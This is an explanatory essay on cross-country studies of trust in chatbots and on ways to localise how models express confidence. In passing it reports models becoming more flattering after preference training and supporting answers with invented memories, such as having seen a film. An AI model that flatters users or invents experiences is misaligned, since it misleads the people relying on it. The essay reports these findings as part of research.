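Most experiments that compare countries measure how people feel about a chatbot, not whether they accept its mistakes. In the largest, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 3,500 people talked to GPT-4o, mostly in their native languages. The conversations lasted about four minutes and covered everyday topics such as food.

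The first experiment involved 1,100 people in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), the chatbot averaged 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. When participants explained what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% its speed. Only 9% mentioned intelligence, although 90% called the chatbot intelligent when asked directly.

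In the second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied two things:

- **Design.** The humanlike version had a name such as Alex and a human emoji. It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The other version had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style.
- **Sociability.** The sociable version showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The other version kept to facts and the task.

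Together, the humanlike design and sociable manner raised the chatbot's humanlike rating by 0.39 points but had no clear effect on how competent or intelligent people found it. A casual, warm style therefore did not make it seem less expert on average, at least in small talk. People may expect more formality from medical or legal advice.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust through behaviour by giving each participant 100 points that were worth money. Participants could send some of them to the chatbot, which received three times that amount and decided how much to give back. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions. But this game tests whether people expect a chatbot to share, and someone who expects it to keep the points can still believe what it says about blood pressure.

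The average effects don't show some differences between countries. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot. In Japan, people reported less trust in the version that had a humanlike design but was not sociable, and they were less inclined to use it again.

These findings are tentative. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, too few to detect small effects reliably. The researchers also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about five would look significant by chance alone.

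Even if the Japanese result is real, it doesn't show whether people disliked the emojis, the human name, the uneven speed or the informal tone. The researchers also wrote the chatbot's instructions in English. An instruction to be informal might lead a model to use a little slang in English but to drop polite verb endings in Japanese, which a stranger could find rude.

### Health topics and emojis

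A smaller experiment compared 297 people in Germany and South Korea who used ExplainitAI, a chatbot built on GPT-4. The Korean participants trusted it more, had better experiences with it and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Across both countries, people trusted it less on contested topics such as migration than on health or entertainment. The experiment also varied how much contextual information the chatbot gave, and the effect depended on the country and the topic.

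The Korean participants may have trusted AI more even before reading the answers. The experiment varied the topic and the amount of explanation, but not how confident or formal the answers sounded, so it provides little evidence about style. It does show that finding a chatbot humanlike is different from trusting it, since Germans and Koreans had both given fairly low humanlike ratings in the ten-country study.

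Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one feature of style, emojis, in *AI chatbots in mental Health*. Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*. The researchers showed 394 Americans and 401 Chinese people conversations, with or without emojis, in which someone asked ChatGPT for help with anxiety or depression. They also varied whether the person shared feelings or asked practical questions, and whether the conversation continued after the first reply.

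Americans rated the information as lower in quality when it came with emojis. When the person in the conversation had shared deep emotional struggles, emojis also made Americans less likely to say they would use the service. Longer conversations raised their ratings on every measure. Chinese participants gave higher ratings overall, and their ratings stayed about the same whatever the researchers changed.

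Petrova notes that many Chinese ratings were at the top of the scale, which may have hidden small effects of style. Participants who give every version the highest score might still prefer one of them, so the ratings are not enough to conclude that Chinese readers ignore style while Americans care about it.

The Chinese participants also read translations. ChatGPT wrote longer and more detailed replies in Chinese than in English, so Lee and colleagues translated the English replies to keep the two sets comparable. This was sensible for a test of emojis, but it means the Chinese participants did not judge the style ChatGPT would normally have used with them.

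### AI's authority in India

A chatbot's authority may come partly from what people believe about AI in general. Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459 for *Because AI is 100% right and safe*. In the survey, 79.2% indicated they accepted AI decisions. The researchers call this "AI authority", meaning that people let AI influence their actions without adequate evidence of what it can do.

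Researchers found four attitudes that leave users vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Self-blame may contribute most to overreliance. People normally trust a source less after it has misled them, but those who blame themselves for a bad answer have no reason to be more careful next time.

An earlier study, *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), offers one reason for this authority. People saw AI as neutral and free of human involvement, which made it more credible. Several respondents also linked high trust in automation to hopes that AI would improve the country's economy and society. In a 2019 survey of several countries, Indians were the most likely to call AI "exciting" and "mostly good for society".

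If people believe an answer because a machine produced it, its wording may matter less than a human expert's does. They could still trust a casual or hesitant answer. But an impersonal style might strengthen the impression that no fallible human was involved. Neither study tested this, and both predate ChatGPT, when most of the AI people in India encountered did not hold long conversations with them.

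The evidence that Indians trust AI too much comes mainly from the interviews, in which people excused the AI's failures. The 79.2% acceptance rate does not show this by itself, since many of the decisions may have been right. Kapania and colleagues also had no comparison group in another country, and some misplaced trust is not specific to India. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, found that interviewees in both the United States and India largely assumed that a chatbot's answers matched the sources it linked to. They often thought it had read and understood those sources as a person would.

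### Too much trust, too little, or neither?

Researchers can show that people trust a chatbot too much or too little only if they know how often it is right. To show that style is the reason, they also have to keep everything else the same. The table applies both tests.

| Comparison | Trust compared with accuracy | Did style alone vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Confident trivia answers in four languages | Some overtrust in all four, most in Japanese; most needless checking in French | Nearly, but the phrases were not equivalent |
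| ChatGPT in Turkish and English | Possible undertrust in Turkish | No, the quality of the answers could differ too |
| Humanlike chatbots in six countries | Unknown | No, many features changed together |
| ExplainitAI in Germany and South Korea | Unknown | No |
| Emojis in the United States and China | Unknown | Yes, for emojis |
| Acceptance of AI in India | Signs of overtrust, but no measure of accuracy | No |

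*How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a study by three master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark. In the study, 24 people asked a chatbot 20 yes-or-no questions. The chatbot began its answers in one of four ways: "I'm sure that", "I think maybe", "The system has found that" or "The system may have found that". This design separates the effect of confidence from the effect of speaking as "I", and it would suit a comparison between countries.

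Confident answers made the chatbot seem more competent, and participants more often chose it as their main source. But some became suspicious when it sounded too sure, and one reported losing trust immediately. Participants could also see Google's top result, and they often trusted it more than the chatbot even when the two agreed.

The experiment included only 24 people in one country, so it can't show whether cultures differ. Researchers could run a larger version in Denmark, Japan and India, using phrases that readers in each country rate as equally confident and including a known share of wrong answers. If Japanese participants then accepted more of the confident wrong answers than Danish participants did, neither the phrases nor the model's accuracy could explain the difference. Researchers would still have to measure how much each group trusted AI beforehand, because people who believe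 almost anything a chatbot tells them would accept more wrong answers however confidently they were phrased.

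## Should a model adopt the local way of sounding expert?

If a chatbot's wording misleads people in some languages, its developers could respond in at least three ways. They could teach it to sound like a local expert. They could choose its wording in each language so that people rely on answers about as often as the answers are right. Or they could make wording matter less by adding numbers, sources and reasons. Researchers have tried parts of each approach, mostly in English.

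### Training on local raters

To teach a chatbot a local style, developers can train it on local raters' choices. But most countries supply few raters, and many of their choices are ones that people anywhere would make. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, try to get more out of such data by concentrating on the choices that set a country apart. They used PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and treated an existing "global" reward model as a stand-in for mainstream taste. The method has three steps:

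1. Score both answers in each pair with the global model, and drop the pair if that model already favours the answer local raters chose.
2. Give each remaining pair a weight, which shrinks as the disagreement grows.
3. Train a copy of the global model on the weighted pairs. This copy becomes the country's reward model.

The weight is

W = min(exp((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1)

where r₊ is the global model's score for the answer that local raters chose, r₋ is its score for the one they rejected, and β controls how fast the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the global model scored the local choice half a point lower, and 0.05 if it scored it three points lower. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement probably reflects a real difference in taste, while a large one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view.

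This reasoning could backfire for hedges. The OpenAssistant reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored plain statements 5.89 points above hedged ones. If local raters preferred the hedged answer, that preference would get a weight of about 0.003, so a local preference for caution would have almost no effect under this method.

The table shows how often reward models built on another OpenAssistant model agreed with local raters, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only the pairs on which the global model disagreed with those raters.

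| Training | All pairs | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All local choices, equally weighted | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, adjusted settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone taught the model to contradict the global model even where local raters agreed with it. Adding the weights fixed this, but the best version overall beat ordinary training by only 1.3 points and was hardly better on disputed pairs. The largest gain was in Mexico, at nearly 7 points. With a newer reward model, Tülu 3, the average gain was close to zero.

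These figures are also shaky. A country needed only a little over 20 participants to qualify, and the researchers kept 15% of them for testing, so some results may depend on the tastes of a handful of people. Oh and colleagues read through examples and noticed that the pairs with the most weight often differed in tone, style or depth rather than facts. That makes the method promising for style, but they did not measure this. The conversations were also in English, so the Mexican results do not show how Mexicans want a chatbot to sound in Spanish.

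### Individual tastes and country labels

A reward model for a whole country will suit many of its people badly if they disagree. Suppose 60% of people in one country prefer formal answers, compared with 40% in another country of the same size, and everyone else prefers casual ones. A chatbot that is formal everywhere suits half of all users. One that is formal in the first country and casual in the second suits 60%, but the other 40% are given the wrong style because of where they live.

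*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adapting to individuals works better. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four versions of Meta's Llama, without knowing which was which. One was the original model, and another had further training on the pooled choices of PRISM participants. A personalised version learned from each participant's own choices, and a prompted version received a written description of the participant.

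The personalised version puts ten "soft tokens" before each message. These are sets of numbers that influence the chatbot as extra words would, but don't correspond to real words. Each participant's tokens blend components that all participants share. Training adjusts the components, the blend and the chatbot together, so that answers the participant chose become more likely than answers they rejected. Part of the training uses a generic blend, which the chatbot can use for new users.

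| Version | Favourite after the first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and knowing who made which choice added only about 1.5 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled version may already have adapted to people through the topics they raised.

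The prompted version is the closest of the four to using a country label. Its replies averaged a rating of 52 when the description included only facts such as age, gender and employment, and 59 when it also summarised the person's earlier choices. The personalised version averaged 65. Much of the prompted version's lower rating is explained by its shorter replies, and leading models would probably make better use of a description. Kirk and colleagues did not test a country label by itself, but their results give little reason to expect that it would help much.

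Participants also found methods that use people's stated preferences or ratings more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history (74.2 versus 52.5 on a 100-point scale).

Local raters could also pass on habits to a model that are unrelated to culture. In PRISM-X, training on preferences made the chatbot more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both, even after the researchers controlled for length. Taking a clear position rather than hedging did not affect an answer's ratings but slightly raised its chance of being ranked first.

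### Telling a model which culture to follow

Cultural prompting is much cheaper than training because a developer only adds an instruction naming the country whose culture the model should follow. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this method on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with a 24-question survey that researchers use to compare national values. They measured how far the models' answers were from those of real people in six countries.

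Seven of the eight models moved closer overall. The total distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When Luther and Brown prompted the models to follow French culture, all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France. The instruction may have made them generally Western rather than French.

The survey covers values such as job security and national pride, so it does not show whether prompting makes a chatbot sound like a French doctor. In Tenzer and colleagues' experiment with Japanese emails, detailed instructions changed names and apologies but hardly affected directness.

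Miao and colleagues warn that adapting to a user's culture can reinforce stereotypes and overlook people who belong to two cultures. They tested units of measurement partly because each country has a standard answer for those, but there is no standard for how often a Korean doctor should hedge.

### Choosing words by their effect

Developers could instead ignore what local experts sound like and look at what users do. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, developed a method of this kind, called listener-aware training, using models that are now old:

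1. A "speaker" model answers 10,000 trivia questions, ten times each, and expresses its confidence in words.
2. A "listener" model reads each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so that it has to go by the wording. It estimates how likely it would be to accept the reply.
3. The researchers rank the replies. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected come top. Right answers that it rejected come next, and wrong answers that it accepted come last.
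4. They train the speaker to favour higher-ranked replies over lower-ranked ones.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed replies to five crowdworkers, leaving out questions whose answers the workers already knew.

| Reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

Before training, the workers accepted 80% of the replies, although only 47% were right. After training, they accepted 60%, and 47% of all replies were still right. They had become much better at rejecting wrong answers and accepted almost as many right ones. The acceptance rate alone would not show this, since people could accept 47% of replies and choose the wrong ones.

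The training had drawbacks. In an automated test of 1,000 questions, the model declined to answer about 25%, up from less than 1%. It was also sometimes rude. When asked in which month Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it answered December, claimed 100% confidence, and added "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The listener judged only whether to accept a reply, so nothing in the training discouraged rudeness. Training a polite Japanese or Korean version would require a separate reward for manners.

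No one seems to have built a multilingual version. It would need a different listener for each language, because speakers of different languages react differently to similar wording. Rathi and colleagues found that people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A realistic Japanese listener would therefore accept more hedged wrong answers at first, and training would push the chatbot to express its doubts more clearly in Japanese.

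Terranova and colleagues have built a tool that could help by estimating how sure a phrase sounds in seven languages. It bases each estimate on similar phrases that people have rated, and its estimates were off by 7.5 percentage points on average. But it doesn't predict whether people will rely on the answer.

Asking a language model to play a Japanese user would be easier, but any simulated user would need checking against real people in each language. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o read participants' actual conversations and, playing those participants, picked their favourite version 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, while the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

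Choosing words by their effect also raises a problem of honesty. Suppose a chatbot is 70% sure of an answer, and has to write "probably" in English and "I really can't be certain" in Japanese for users to rely on it equally. The Japanese phrase then misrepresents the chatbot's confidence, even if it leads to better decisions. Ulmer and colleagues point out that even people who speak the same language will act differently on the same hedge, because some tolerate more risk.

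### Numbers, sources and reasons

Stating confidence as a number doesn't fully avoid these problems, because the way a number is written also affects how people read it. People usually read a round figure such as 50% as approximate and 52% as precise. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which "It is 60% certain" seemed more trustworthy and "I am 60% certain" more agreeable. Readers who are less comfortable with numbers may misread either wording, and a chatbot's percentage can lead readers to assume a calculation that never took place.

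Confidence figures also have to be accurate. In the tests by Terranova and colleagues, models sometimes stated less than 25% confidence in their choice among four options, which is lower than the odds of a blind guess being right. Developers could instead calculate a figure from the model's internal probabilities, which were the best guide on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended answers, however, both methods were poorly calibrated, and the internal probabilities were worse, with an average error of 0.54 compared with 0.49 for the model's own words.

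Sources let readers check an answer, but many won't. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* often favoured long lists of references that were not credible. An English source is also of little use to someone who reads only Bengali.

A model can persuade people with false reasons. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models often supported their answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film at the cinema. In PRISM-X, concrete detail predicted higher ratings better than any other trait the researchers scored, and the score for detail did not depend on its accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues want models to explain why they are unsure, but note that researchers have no agreed standard for measuring a model's uncertainty, which makes such explanations hard to check.

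Readers in different countries may respond to these signals more uniformly than to hedges. In the climate survey, speakers of different languages interpreted the words more similarly when numerical ranges were printed beside them. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that people in all 24 countries they studied considered scientists more credible than gurus. Neither study tested how people weigh reasons, which could vary more if German academics really do expect readers to work harder than English-speaking academics do.

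### Better understanding or easier persuasion?

The main disagreement is about how a fluent local style affects people's judgment. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and users rely on 60% of both the right and the wrong answers, they rely on 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A local style that raises reliance to 80% would increase those numbers to 64 and 16.

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the net benefit rises from 36 to 48. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, the net loss grows from 12 to 16. In this example, the style increases the existing gain or loss by a third, so it helps only if a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. If the chatbot gets only 60% of answers right, that limit falls to 1.5 times. Chatbots have generally been less accurate outside English, so a more persuasive style could be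 most dangerous in the languages where the current style sounds most foreign.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that style also affects understanding. A patient who follows an explanation easily may be more likely to notice that part of it doesn't fit their case. If so, a local style would raise reliance on right answers more than on wrong ones. Supporters can also point out that keeping the present style carries its own risk, because people may dismiss good advice that sounds awkward or foreign.

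Critics can point out that, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, developers could misuse their method to produce persuasion or misinformation tailored to a region.

Both sides are partly right, because the answer depends on which part of style is being adapted. There is a good case for using local forms of address and familiar vocabulary, since they reveal little about whether an answer is right. Expressions of certainty affect people's decisions, so they should depend on accuracy first and local custom second. This distinction is hard to apply when a phrase conveys both politeness and uncertainty, as when a Japanese speaker adds "I think" partly to be polite.

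### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) similarly states that localisation in ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products "may affect language or tone" but cannot change the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI is testing a localised version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching approaches.

The line between tone and content is hard to draw for hedges. Changing "this drug is safe in pregnancy" to "this drug may be safe in pregnancy" softens the tone but also changes the claim.

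OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives its rules different levels of authority. Under the October 2025 version, localisation may not override anything above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, "Do not lie" was above that level, but "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. If those levels still apply, a local version of ChatGPT could express doubt less often or differently, as long as it did not lie.

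Developers use system messages, which are background instructions, for cultural prompting. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use these messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec in areas including honesty and style. Running such tests separately in each language could reveal whether a change of tone had also changed the facts.

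### An experiment to compare the approaches

Researchers could compare the three approaches by giving people the same answers in different wording. The test might cover English, German, Japanese and Hindi, with 200 health and science questions whose answers are the same everywhere. About 70% of the chatbot's answers should be right, with the same mistakes in every language. Each answer also needs a well-calibrated confidence figure, because no wording can help if the figure behind it is useless.

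The researchers would prepare four versions of each answer:

- **Translation:** a professional translation of the chatbot's English answer, for comparison.
- **Local style:** the answer as a local expert would explain it to the public. The expert sees the confidence figure but doesn't know whether the answer is right.
- **Tuned wording:** the translation with phrases that had the intended effect in a pilot study. For an answer with 70% confidence, this means a phrase that led about 70% of local people to rely on it.
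- **Open evidence:** a plain statement with the confidence figure, a source in the reader's language and a one-sentence reason.

With 100 people for each version in each language, the experiment would need 1,600 participants. The researchers would assign versions at random, recruit both bilinguals and people who speak little English, and ask everyone beforehand how much they trust AI. Each participant would decide whether to rely on 40 answers or look them up, which gives 64,000 decisions. Participants would gain one point for a right answer. For a wrong answer, half of them would lose one point and the rest would lose five. As in the LACIE study, the researchers would exclude questions whose answers a participant already knew.

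| Outcome | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reliance on right answers minus reliance on wrong ones | To see how well people tell them apart (the main outcome) |
| Points earned with small and large penalties | To see whether extra reliance pays off |
| Separate ratings of expertise, politeness and clarity | To see whether a local style sounds more knowledgeable or just more polite |
| A short quiz on what the answer advised | To measure understanding |
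| A final choice among all four versions of one answer | To see how much tastes differ within a country |

If the local style raised reliance on right and wrong answers equally and left quiz scores unchanged, it would have made the chatbot more persuasive without helping people judge its answers. If quiz scores rose and people relied more only on the right answers, the case for adaptation would be much stronger. Tuned wording would have to reduce reliance on wrong answers in all four languages to justify a pilot study in each. If open evidence worked about equally well everywhere, developers could adapt only vocabulary and manners and leave expressions of confidence unchanged. If people's final choices varied as much within Japan as between Japan and Germany, letting users choose a style would be better than guessing it from their language.
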